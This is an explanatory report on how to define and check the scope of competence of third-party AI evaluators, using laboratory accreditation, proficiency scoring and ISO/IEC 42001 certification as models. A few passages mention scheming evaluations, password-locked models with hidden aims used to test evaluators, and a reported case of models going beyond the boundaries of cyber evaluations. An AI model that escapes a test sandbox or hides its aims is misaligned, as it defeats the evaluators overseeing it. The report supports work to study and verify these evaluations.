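# Defining and verifying the scope of competence of third-party AI evaluators

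## What it means for an AI evaluator to be competent within a scope

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests or assesses an AI system it neither built nor uses, and reports its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists a wide range of candidates for this work: specialist companies and non-profits, law and accounting firms, government bodies, and security firms that break into clients' computers on request to find weak points. Some evaluators already specialise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, METR studies whether a model could carry out AI research by itself, while Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims.

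An evaluator's scope of competence is the stated set of systems, properties, methods and conditions for which it can give valid results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that official recognition should cover "defined categories of work, not universal competence". For example, approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not also allow a firm to assess the cyber capabilities of a company's systems. It is harder to decide where one category ends and the next begins, and to verify that a firm has the skill a category requires.

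The question arose because demand for evaluators grew faster than the ability to tell good ones from bad. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and vouching for AI systems. About 12,500 people worked in the sector, and third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. Officials could not tell how good the services were, and the firms told them that suitable staff were hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum reported in the same year that few organisations could assess the most capable models rigorously and securely. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues still described the pool of qualified evaluators as small, though their evidence was interviews with 15 practitioners and experts that Groves, Winecoff and Bogen published in *Going pro?* (2025). Meanwhile, legislators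 had begun to rely on these evaluators. Illinois, for example, will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

### Competence, independence and access

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines a third party as independent of whoever provides the thing being tested, with no interest in it as a user. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, and call a paid outside auditor a second party. Few of the firms that test frontier models would meet this stricter definition, since most of that testing is done under privately negotiated contracts with developers. The broader definition is more useful for questions of competence, because having a contract with a developer doesn't change an evaluator's skill.

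In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Competence is the ability to do the work and get valid results. An evaluator can have one without the other. A university laboratory that takes no money from developers may never have run an AI agent, while a developer's own testers may be the best at running them.

Access, meaning what the developer lets the evaluator see and use, is separate from competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that developers decide who can access their models and how, and that sending prompts and reading the answers is not enough for many rigorous audits. A skilled evaluator with poor access should draw a narrower conclusion, but is no less skilled. Over time, however, poor access can limit both competence and the evidence for it. A team that has never been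 allowed to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) has had little chance to learn how to do so on frontier systems, and cannot point to any such work.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator may apply a method perfectly and still learn nothing useful if the method cannot support the claim. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a well-run exam on pathogens may show only that a model knows microbiology, and provide little evidence about whether it could help someone make a weapon. A scope that names a method is therefore only as useful as the evidence for that method, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists for the question they are trying to answer.

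### The main kinds of evaluation work

"Evaluating AI" covers several jobs. Most of the terms below appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

- A capability test measures how well a model can do certain tasks, such as answering graduate-level science questions.
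- A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whatever else it could do.
- Red-teaming is adversarial: the testers attack the system and look for a way past its safeguards.
- An agentic evaluation gives the system tools and a long task, and follows what it does over many steps.
- A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search, to see whether the model makes them better at a task.
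- An audit of an organisation examines a company's records, practices and claims against stated requirements, and may involve no testing of a model at all.

The network's guide deals almost entirely with automated capability tests, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, because new evaluators will probably start with these. For agentic evaluations, it only lists some of the extra problems: how reliably the agent performs, how to design the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), and how to set up the sandbox (the sealed computing environment where the agent runs).

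Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The network also warns of the opposite mistake, in which the evaluator tunes its set-up so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects what the model can do elsewhere. Either way, the score depends partly on the evaluator's skill, so two firms can run the same test on the same model and get different scores.

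### Five axes for bounding a scope

The obvious ways to bound an evaluator's scope are by the system's architecture, its modality, its level of capability, the domain in which people use it, and the category of risk, but none of these boundaries is as clear as it sounds.

One natural way to divide AI systems by architecture is to separate older predictive systems, such as a model that scores loan applications, from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that the two may require different skills. Predictive systems have fairly settled tests for bias. A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a change of spelling can shift the answer substantially, so the tester has to be good at designing prompts and checking how much the results depend on them. One interviewee called the evaluation of agents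 "80% non-overlapping" with that of existing generative models, though this is an impression and not a measurement. But a chatbot can become an agent without any change to the underlying model, once someone gives it tools and lets it run on its own. "Architecture" in a scope therefore has to mean how the whole system is built, and developers change that constantly.

Modality is the kind of data a system takes in or produces. A scope might include text and exclude images, audio and robot movement. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that evaluations concentrated on text models, so most evaluators' experience is presumably with text models too. But many models now handle several kinds of data together, and the harm may come from the combination. For example, a sentence and a photograph that are each harmless alone can form a dangerous request together. A firm with a text-only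 scope can test part of such a product but cannot vouch for the whole.

A scope defined by capability level might separate frontier models from the rest. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the best current systems by at most a year on a wide range of benchmarks. This line is meant to move, so a firm that earned a "frontier" scope last year earned it on different systems from the ones the word covers now. A threshold based on training compute could stay fixed, but Brundage and colleagues prefer capabilities because they relate more directly to risk. A capability-based scope can also be circular, because an evaluator may have to test a model to learn whether its scope allows it to test that model.

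Groves and colleagues illustrate deployment domain with finance and social media, where an evaluator needs different knowledge of the rules and of what can go wrong. Defining scope by domain works well enough for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a single domain. Kalkar and colleagues mention a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an outside evaluation. There are also borderline cases, such as a health insurer's symptom checker, which could belong to healthcare or finance.

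Risk category is perhaps the most natural way to divide competence, since experts already specialise this way. Brundage and colleagues use four categories: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. These are too broad to define an evaluator's competence. Misuse, for example, includes both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and hardly anyone is expert in both. When they suggest specialty endorsements for individual auditors, Brundage and colleagues instead list capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity, which mixes types of risk with types of method.

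The five axes do not cover the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a frontier model should disclose, including the model's access to tools, the elicitation methods and the resources available. A scope could specify such conditions in advance, but it should be broader than a single finding. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system, in a particular use, with particular users. An evaluator can be competent to test the next version too, even though it has to run the test again.

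### An example: from healthcare chatbots to a coding agent

Suppose a firm tests healthcare chatbots. Its staff, several of them clinicians, write questions a patient might ask and grade the chatbot's answers for harm, partly by hand and partly with a language model whose grades they check against a doctor's. The firm is good at this. Now a developer asks it to test whether a new coding agent could help someone break into computer networks.

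The modality has hardly changed, if code counts as text, but almost everything else has. The system is now an agent, the domain is software, the risk is deliberate misuse rather than a wrong answer to an honest question, and the model may be more capable than any the firm has worked with.

Some of the firm's skills seem to carry over. It knows how to define what it is measuring before it starts, how many test items it needs to distinguish a real difference from chance, how much the wording of a prompt can change a score, and how to check an automatic grader against human judgement. Its record-keeping and confidentiality practices should also be useful. Whether these skills transfer still has to be tested, because the firm's good reputation in healthcare is not evidence enough that they do.

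An evaluator who moves to a new kind of risk clearly has to show knowledge of that risk. The Frontier Model Forum would match assessors to risks, with a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones. The specialist has to assess the test itself as well as interpret its output. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, and a clinician would not know whether this tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

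The firm would also have to show that it can elicit an agent's full capabilities. In its earlier work, a bad answer was itself the finding, because the firm was testing how the chatbot treats ordinary patients. In a cyber capability test, a failure could mean that the agent cannot break in, or that the firm gave it poor tools or stopped it after one hour when it needed ten. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A firm that tested a coding agent this way would tend to judge it safer than it is.

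Competence also includes being able to contain the model during testing. A coding agent on a hacking test, perhaps with its safeguards lowered, can do far more to the evaluator's own computers than a healthcare chatbot with no tools. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. If that can happen to partners already doing this work, a new evaluator should have to demonstrate that its sandbox works before it receives the model.

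The firm could quickly fill the gap in its cyber knowledge by bringing in help. Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both allow for consortia and specialist subcontractors, with a lead organisation answerable for the whole evaluation when work is subcontracted. But the healthcare firm, as lead, might not be able to tell good cyber work from bad.

### Scopes that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose the firm's approval had read "evaluation of language models". The firm could have taken the job alone, and its report that the agent posed little cyber risk would have looked just like one from competent evaluators. A scope that is too broad gives false assurance and widens what Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors have undertaken to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party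 AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

If scopes are too narrow, too few evaluators will qualify for each one. With only three options on each of the five axes, there are 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, scopes, and many would have one qualified firm or none. During the final drafting round of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the European think tank interface proposed requiring developers to use outside assessors unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. Under a rule like that, the more narrowly regulators define scopes, the more models would go without outside assessment.

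Scopes that are too narrow lead to a shortage of evaluators, which shows up at once as delays and complaints. Scopes that are too wide lead to false assurance, which may stay hidden until something goes wrong, so most of the pressure will probably be towards wide scopes. For individual professionals, Groves and colleagues suggest a compromise of identifying the skills that apply to AI systems generally and certifying the specialised ones in modular tracks. This saves people from having to prove the same statistical skills twice, but somebody still has to decide which skills count as general.

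### Forms of recognition and ways of checking

ISO/IEC distinguishes accreditation from certification. Accreditation is an independent body's attestation that an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in specific assessment activities. Certification is an independent attestation about a product, person, process or management system, and doesn't cover an assessor's competence to assess. A testing firm can therefore truthfully call itself certified when the certificate covers only its management system and nobody has observed it testing a model.

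Registration is entry on an official list, which may or may not require a check of competence. The UK government describes professional registration as an assessment of a person's skills and experience against professional standards. Designation is a public authority's decision that an organisation may perform a role defined in law. In California, a 2026 law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, and a companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register.

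*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audits, certification and accreditation, which check a claim, the person making it, or the assessor. Checking the assessor requires its own methods.

The cheapest way to check an evaluator's competence is to read its records, including staff qualifications, written procedures and past reports. Examinations test what individual staff know, though a firm with well-qualified staff can still run its tests badly. In a witnessed assessment, an assessor watches the evaluator do real work. A proficiency test gives several organisations the same item and compares their results with a reference value. Kalkar and colleagues, who borrow the idea from forensic science, propose including such tests in routine work where feasible, so that evaluators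 do not know which case is the test. Finally, someone can repeat the evaluator's past work. Brundage and colleagues propose that a second auditor with equivalent access redo an audit, although the Frontier Model Forum cautions that models' randomness and developers' secrecy about their methods can make exact repetition impossible.

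## How testing laboratories have their scope defined and checked

Laboratories that test steel, food or electrical goods have written limits on their competence, and the system for setting and checking those limits is far more developed than anything in AI evaluation. The main standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories and calibration laboratories (the ones that check measuring instruments). According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from an American accreditation body, assessors examine a laboratory's management and its technical competence, including its staff, methods and equipment and the validity of its results. Each accreditation covers a defined scope rather than testing in general. Certificates from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, refer to "technical competence for a defined scope", and a separate schedule lists what that scope contains.

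### One line of a scope

ISO/IEC 17011 (2017), the standard for accreditation bodies, requires a testing laboratory's scope to identify at least the materials or products tested, the characteristic tested for, the type of test and, where appropriate, the technique or equipment used. NATA's *Specific Accreditation Guidance* (2025), which applies to Australian laboratories that test manufactured goods, adds the range or limitation of each test.

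CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2021), a certificate that China's national accreditation body gave to a materials laboratory in Shanghai, has an 18-page schedule of such lines. This is the first one, in translation:

| Part of the line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item tested | Steel and alloys |
| Property | Content of carbon, silicon, manganese and 16 other elements |
| Method | Spark-discharge atomic emission spectrometry, under the Chinese standard GB/T 4336-2016 |
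| Range | Carbon 0.1–1.1%, silicon 0.15–1.2%, manganese 0.20–1.50%, with further limits for other elements |

In this method, a spark vaporises a little of the metal, and the light the vapour gives off shows which elements are present and how much of each. The laboratory can report 0.5% carbon under its accreditation, but not 3%, which would be typical of cast iron. The same machine might well produce a number for cast iron, but the accreditation gives a customer no reason to trust that number.

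A line for an AI evaluator could take the same form. The item might be agents built on text-based language models, the property might be their success rate at breaking into practice networks, and the method might be a named set of tasks with a stated scaffold and grader. The range is harder to define, but it might be tasks that take a human expert up to eight hours, because a set-up that works for short tasks can fail on long ones. Architecture and modality would go into the item, risk category into the property, and capability level into the range.

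### Who accredits the laboratory, and who checks the accreditor

Each country usually has one or a few accreditation bodies. The British government has appointed UKAS as the only national one. Under ISO/IEC's rules, an accreditor may not sell consultancy or carry out the kind of testing that it accredits. Before it starts an application, it must review whether it has the competence and the people to assess that laboratory, and the team it sends must know the specific scope. It must also watch each of its assessors at work at least every three years, unless it has other good evidence that they are still competent.

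Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. To join the recognition arrangement run by ILAC, the international association for laboratory accreditation, a body had to pass such an evaluation. Members of the arrangement accept one another's accredited results, so an exporter doesn't have to repeat the same test in every country.

On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which did similar work for certification bodies (BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). Global ACI announced a new recognition arrangement starting the same day (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, counted 156 accreditation bodies among the first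 members. The old ILAC and IAF marks on certificates remain valid during the transition (NATA, *A Milestone for Global Accreditation*), and the target date for a common mark is 1 May 2027 (Global ACI, *Newsletter*, November 2026).

Peer evaluation should work well for steel, since many accreditors have long assessed metals laboratories. It would be weaker for AI at first. If no accreditor employs people who understand agentic evaluations, accreditors can confirm that a peer followed the procedures, but not that the peer could recognise a bad test.

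### From application to accreditation

ISO/IEC 17011 outlines the process, and each accreditor fills in the details. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes the British version.

The laboratory begins by proposing its own scope, including the limits of what it can do, and sends UKAS its quality manual and technical documents. UKAS will consider a kind of test it has never accredited, but it may have to set up a development project first, which takes longer and costs more. The first evaluators of frontier models to apply would probably need such a project.

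Next, the assessors read the documents and can end the process there if the documents are poor. A newcomer can ask for a pre-assessment, in which UKAS points out gaps. UKAS may not advise on how to fill them, because it would later be judging its own advice.

When the assessors then visit, the lead assessor normally examines the management system, and technical assessors who know the field examine the tests. ISO/IEC requires them to look at a sample of work that represents the whole scope, and to give reasons if they do not witness any of it. UKAS prefers to watch real jobs but will accept a demonstration. If the law or a contract reserves the work for accredited laboratories, UKAS can use other techniques and watch a real job soon after it grants accreditation. AI evaluators would often need a similar arrangement, since a developer may not want an assessor present while an evaluator tests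 the developer's unreleased model. The obvious substitute would be a demonstration on a model with public weights, though this would show less about how well the evaluator can test the newest systems.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires the laboratory to do two things, both of which the assessors check. First, it has to authorise its staff for specific tasks, such as validating a method or reviewing results. Even a good chemist who has just joined can't sign off a carbon analysis until the laboratory has established that he or she is competent to do it. Second, the laboratory has to validate any method that it designed or modified, and any standard method that it uses outside the intended purpose. Validation means showing with evidence that the method is fit for its use, for example by testing samples of known composition, or by changing the conditions slightly to see whether the result changes.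 If the laboratory uses a standard method as written, it only has to verify that it can perform the method properly.

The assessors record any failures to meet the standard. A new applicant to UKAS has up to three months to show that it has found the cause of each problem and corrected it. Someone who took no part in the assessment then makes the accreditation decision, and UKAS publishes the schedule on its website. A laboratory can ask UKAS to keep some details private for security reasons, which evaluators of biological or cyber risks might well want to do.

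### Surveillance, extension and loss of scope

ISO/IEC allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years and requires the accreditor to assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. UKAS is stricter and uses a four-year cycle, with a first surveillance assessment after about six months, yearly ones after that, and a full reassessment in the fourth year. UKAS must assess every technical activity in the scope at least once per cycle, and some of its visits are unannounced. Between visits, the laboratory must tell UKAS about significant changes in its staff, key equipment or technical capability.

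An accredited laboratory can apply to extend its scope at any time. Suppose the firm that tests healthcare chatbots was accredited for that work and wanted to add cyber tests of coding agents. It would send UKAS new technical documents at least three months before it wanted the assessment, and UKAS would decide whether to review documents, interview staff, witness a test or do all of these. The delay could be a serious problem, because frontier developers often release a new model in less than three months.

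An accreditor can also reduce, suspend or withdraw an accreditation. Reduction is the most precise of these sanctions. If the Shanghai laboratory's carbon results became unreliable, CNAS could remove carbon from its scope and leave the other 18 elements in place. ISO/IEC requires an accreditor to start withdrawing accreditation if it finds fraud or deliberate concealment, and a laboratory that loses some or all of its scope has to tell the affected clients without undue delay. AI evaluators have nothing like this. A company might stop hiring a firm that made a bad mistake in one kind of test, but the firm's next client might not find out about the mistake.

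### Fixed and flexible scopes

The steel line above is a fixed scope. It lists exact activities, and the laboratory needs a new assessment to add another. EA (2019), the association of European accreditation bodies, explained why some laboratories find this too restrictive. A laboratory can lose a contract while it waits for an extension, and customers struggle to read very long technical lists. EA also saw a problem with the principle of a fixed scope, because a list of the tests an organisation can run does not describe its ability to apply the same skills to new tests.

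Under a flexible scope, the laboratory can make some changes on its own authority. ILAC's *Návod pro popis rozsahu akreditace* (2024), the Czech edition of its guidelines on describing scopes, gives examples of what a testing laboratory might change:

- The item. A laboratory that measures cadmium in fruit and jam can start measuring it in vegetable products.
- The property. It can go from cadmium to other trace elements in food.
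- The performance of the method, such as its range or its measurement uncertainty.
- The method itself, if the new one is equivalent. For example, a laboratory that tests welds with ultrasound can adopt a similar procedure from a different standards organisation.

ILAC does not let a laboratory use a flexible scope to take on work that needs a new competence, meaning one the accreditor has not assessed. The accreditor decides what counts as new. A testing laboratory may not introduce a new measurement principle either. Portail Qualité's *A012*, the Luxembourg rules on the same subject, defines a measurement principle as the physical, chemical or biological phenomenon that a test relies on.

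An AI benchmark doesn't rely on any such phenomenon, so accreditors would have to draw this limit in some other way. They could go by how the evaluator gets its evidence, and treat automatic grading against a known answer, expert judgement of free text, and human uplift studies as separate principles. An evaluator could then replace one set of hacking tasks with a newer set without a fresh assessment, but would need one before it ran its first uplift study. It is less clear whether a firm should need a fresh assessment if it keeps its tasks and grader but starts giving the model tools. The evidence is of the same kind, but most of the difficulty of agentic evaluation arises when the model is given tools.

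Flexible scope also brings extra duties. EA requires the laboratory to have a documented process for designing and validating new activities, and to publish an up-to-date list of what it does under the flexible scope. If a customer asks for something that falls inside the boundaries but is not yet on the list, the laboratory has to explain that it can't issue an accredited report until it has validated the method. If the validation fails, the laboratory has to find out why, and may have to narrow the boundaries. The accreditor examines examples of how the laboratory has used its flexible scope, and can withdraw it. In deciding whether to grant flexible scope, the accreditor considers the complexity of the work and the stability of the technical staff, among other things. Staff stability could be a problem for AI evaluators, who compete with developers for the same people.

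Flexible scopes are becoming more common. *Shaping the future of accreditation* announced that DAkkS, the German accreditation body, would offer them for every kind of activity it accredits, unless a law or sector rule prevents it. DAkkS assesses a laboratory's new activities at the next surveillance visit, so until then customers may receive accredited results from a method that no outsider has examined. The risk is small for a test of cadmium in carrots, but greater for a new test of whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon, because the developer may release the model before the assessors arrive.

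### Proficiency tests

A proficiency test shows whether a laboratory gets the right answer, whereas most of the checks described so far concern how it works. The definition that CNAS (2018) uses in the Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 17025 requires the organiser to set the criteria for judging participants in advance. ILAC had a separate policy, ILAC P9, on how accreditors should use these tests.

The commonest score is the z-score:

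z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the participant's result and X is the assigned value, the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. σ, the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, is the spread the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose, which may be larger or smaller than the actual spread of the results. By the usual convention, an absolute value of z up to 2 is satisfactory, one above 2 but below 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

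The E<sub>n</sub> number takes account of how uncertain each result is:

E<sub>n</sub> = (x − X) / √(U<sub>x</sub>² + U<sub>X</sub>²)

U<sub>x</sub> and U<sub>X</sub> are the expanded uncertainties of the participant's result and the assigned value. Each is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range with about 95% confidence. A result passes if E<sub>n</sub> is between −1 and 1.

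In an invented example, six evaluators each run the same 100-task agent benchmark once on the same version of a model. The organiser has already run the benchmark 20 times and found that the agent completes 60% of the tasks, so X = 60. The organiser chooses σ = 5 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Score (%) | z | E<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | 57 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| C | 64 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
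| D | 59 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| E | 55 | −1.0 | −0.49 |
| F | 44 | −3.2 | −1.57 |

F fails on both measures, and bad luck is a poor explanation. If each task is an independent trial with a 60% chance of success, the standard deviation of a score on 100 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. F is 16 points below the assigned value, which is more than three standard deviations. The true standard deviation is probably lower here, because everyone ran the same tasks and the agent will reliably pass some and fail others.

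But agent tests are expensive, and F might have run only 25 of the tasks. If it passed 11, its score is still 44% and its z is still −3.2, but the standard deviation is now 9.8 points. Under the same assumption, and with σ fixed, a perfectly competent evaluator would get a z of 3 or worse, and so fail, about 15% of the time, compared with about 0.3% on 100 tasks. The E<sub>n</sub> number handles this better. F's expanded uncertainty has doubled to about 20 points, so its E<sub>n</sub> shrinks to −0.80 and it passes. However, an evaluator can pass almost any test by declaring a large enough uncertainty. F could defend a result of 44% ± 20 points, but that would not much help someone deciding whether to release the model.

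The verdict also depends on where the assigned value comes from. If the organiser had no result of its own and used the median of the six scores, X would be 58. F's z would then be −2.8, which is a warning rather than a failure.

Prompts and tools can change the verdict even more. Suppose F stopped the agent after 50 steps on each task, while the others allowed 200. F then raises its limit to 200, reruns all 100 tasks with the same staff and model, and gets 58%, a z of −0.4. If the instructions set a limit of 200 steps, F's first result shows that it did not follow them. It shows poor elicitation if the instructions left the limit open, and that may be what the organiser wanted to learn.

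A seventh evaluator, G, might find a better prompt and better tools and score 78%. Its z-score would be 3.6, so it would fail. In chemistry this would be right, because a reading that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low. But in a test of what a model can do at its best, G may be the most skilled of the seven, and the other six and the organiser may have underestimated the model. The organiser could instead set the assigned value to the highest score that other participants can reproduce, and penalise only scores below it. It would also need some unseen tasks, in case G had just tuned its set-up to the benchmark.

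Two exercises would probably be best. One would fix the prompts, tools and budget and check that evaluators can carry out a procedure accurately. The other would let evaluators choose these themselves and check how well they elicit the model's capabilities. AI safety institutes have already run joint tests of the same models, which could be a starting point, but a proficiency test also needs an assigned value and a pass limit that the organiser sets beforehand.

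### Laboratories with AI in their scope

Some laboratories are already accredited to work on AI systems, or on systems that depend heavily on AI, such as biometric systems. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French accreditor COFRAC accredited CLR Labs under ISO/IEC 17025 for "standards-based evaluations for digital identity, biometrics and cybersecurity". The company described itself as the first biometric laboratory in Europe to receive this accreditation from a European national accreditor.

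Biometric testing is a working example of a scope bounded by modality. The system takes in one kind of data, such as a face or a fingerprint, and answers a narrow question, usually whether this is the right person. The tester knows the true answer because it recruited the people, so it can count how often the system accepts a stranger, rejects the real user, or is fooled by a photograph or mask. Modern face recognition uses neural networks, so a neural network inside the product does not prevent accreditation. But modality is only part of the reason this scope works. A chatbot that can describe a photograph also takes in images, and experience of counting false matches would be of little help in judging whether its descriptions are harmful.

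A second example is the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. In June 2025 the American accreditor ANAB (2025) extended the laboratory's scope to standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technologies, including AI-powered factory automation. This accreditation is under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, so it doesn't show that the laboratory's tests are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory also belongs to NVIDIA, which develops AI systems itself. Accreditors do accredit manufacturers' own laboratories, and CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2024), for example, covers one run by HARTING, which makes electrical connectors. An accreditation mark therefore doesn't show that a laboratory is a third party.

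A laboratory's name can also mislead. *Certyfikat akredytacji laboratorium badawczego Nr AB 261* (2025) confirms that the laboratories of Poland's Łukasiewicz Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity meet ISO/IEC 17025, but it lists no tests and refers the reader to a separate scope document. The certificate alone does not rule out an accreditation that covers only electrical safety, so anyone relying on an accreditation has to read its scope document. The standard named on the certificate also matters. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, for example, covers audits of a company's AI management system, not tests of its models.

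More AI scopes may follow as standards bodies write test methods that a scope can name. IEC (2025) has drafted a test method for AI that reads lung images, intended partly for third-party laboratories. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型* (2025) is a national standard for evaluating large models, with separate metrics for understanding and generation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and other parts of the series cover red-teaming and prompt-based generative systems.

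### How far the comparison with laboratories holds

Laboratory accreditation depends on stable test items, reference materials and validated methods. AI evaluation partly meets the first requirement. A model with fixed weights is in some ways better than a steel sample, because every participant in a proficiency test can have an identical copy and testing doesn't use it up. However, evaluators often access frontier models through a developer's online service, where the developer can change the system prompt, safety filters or model without telling them. Proficiency test organisers can deal with a model's randomness by repeating the test. To avoid unannounced changes, they would need the developer to freeze a version, or they would have to use open-weight models, which may be easier to test than the models people most want tested.

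AI evaluation has very few reference materials. A steel laboratory can test its machine on a piece of metal with a certified carbon content, but nobody can supply a model whose ability to help a novice make a pathogen has been certified. The nearest substitute is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden aim, or to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. They then see whether the evaluator finds what they planted. This gives a known right answer, but it is a weaker check than certified steel because a planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself in training.

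Validated methods exist for only some questions. With lung images, doctors can establish which patients had the disease, and a laboratory can compare the software's answers with the doctors'. With hacking tasks, the laboratory can check whether the agent retrieved the hidden string, so it can at least validate its scoring, though not necessarily the inference from practice tasks to real attacks. For scheming, there is no agreed method whose results anyone has checked against how models behave outside the test, and publishing a standard method would not supply that check.

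PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a consultancy study for the British communications regulator, looked at 11 schemes in five sectors and concluded that mature approaches do not always suit new technologies. It found third-party accreditation especially slow to adapt because it involves so many organisations and specific rules. The study is weak evidence because it was based on seven weeks of desk research with few interviews, but three-month extensions and two-year intervals also suggest that accreditation adapts slowly.

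Flexible scopes, which exist for fields that change, are a good answer to the complaint about speed. A laboratory with a good process for designing and validating methods doesn't need permission for every new one, and an evaluator could use the same freedom to keep up with new models and tasks. Flexible scopes help less with the missing reference materials, because a laboratory still needs such materials to validate a change. If it adds vegetables to its cadmium scope, for example, it validates the change with vegetables of known cadmium content. A flexible scope looks feasible for automatically scored hacking tests, since an evaluator could check each new task by having human experts solve it and confirming that the grader accepts their solutions. An evaluator of scheming would have only planted examples to validate against, so an accreditor that gave it a flexible scope would mostly be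 relying on the evaluator's own judgement of whether its new tests work.

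## Britain: accredited certification bodies and a planned assurance profession

UKAS first accredited a firm to certify AI management systems in November 2025. Such a firm audits how an organisation manages AI, which is different from testing what a model does. Two months earlier, the British government had published a plan to create a profession of qualified individuals and set aside the accreditation of assurance firms for the time being.

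### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The certificates are for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems in organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An AI management system consists of an organisation's policies and objectives for AI and the processes for achieving them. The organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to deal with them, such as checks on training data or human review of a model's decisions. It lists the controls in a "statement of applicability", which also defines what the certificate covers.

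A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies that do the audits. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, reproduces these requirements. The auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether the client has achieved its own objectives.

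An accredited certifier is therefore competent to say that an organisation has a working system for managing AI within a stated scope. Suppose a company sells a healthcare chatbot, and its procedures require a safety test before every release. The auditors can check that staff ran the test, recorded the failures and acted on them. They don't have to run the test themselves, so a company with a poor test might pass by following it faithfully. A good auditor could notice that the test is poor, but nobody has checked that the auditor could design a better one.

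ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The general standard for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, also bans the certifier's mark from products and laboratory test reports. A certification cycle normally lasts three years, with annual audits. The chatbot company could replace its underlying model several times in that time and remain certified.

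### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 divides a certifier's work into three functions. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets out the kinds of knowledge that each one needs:

| Knowledge | Choosing the audit team | Auditing | Reviewing reports and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
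| General skills for auditing AI management systems | – | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal obligations on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI terms, tools and methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The client's business sector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The client's products, processes and organisation | – | Yes | Yes |

The people who choose the audit team decide what competence each audit needs, but the requirements for their own knowledge are the lightest. They have to know the basic concepts of AI and the terminology and risks of the client's sector, but not the client's products or technologies such as machine learning. Someone who doesn't know how an agent differs from a chatbot could easily send chatbot specialists to audit a company that makes coding agents. The certifier must have access to technical experts for advice, which should help if the people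 choosing the team realise they need it.

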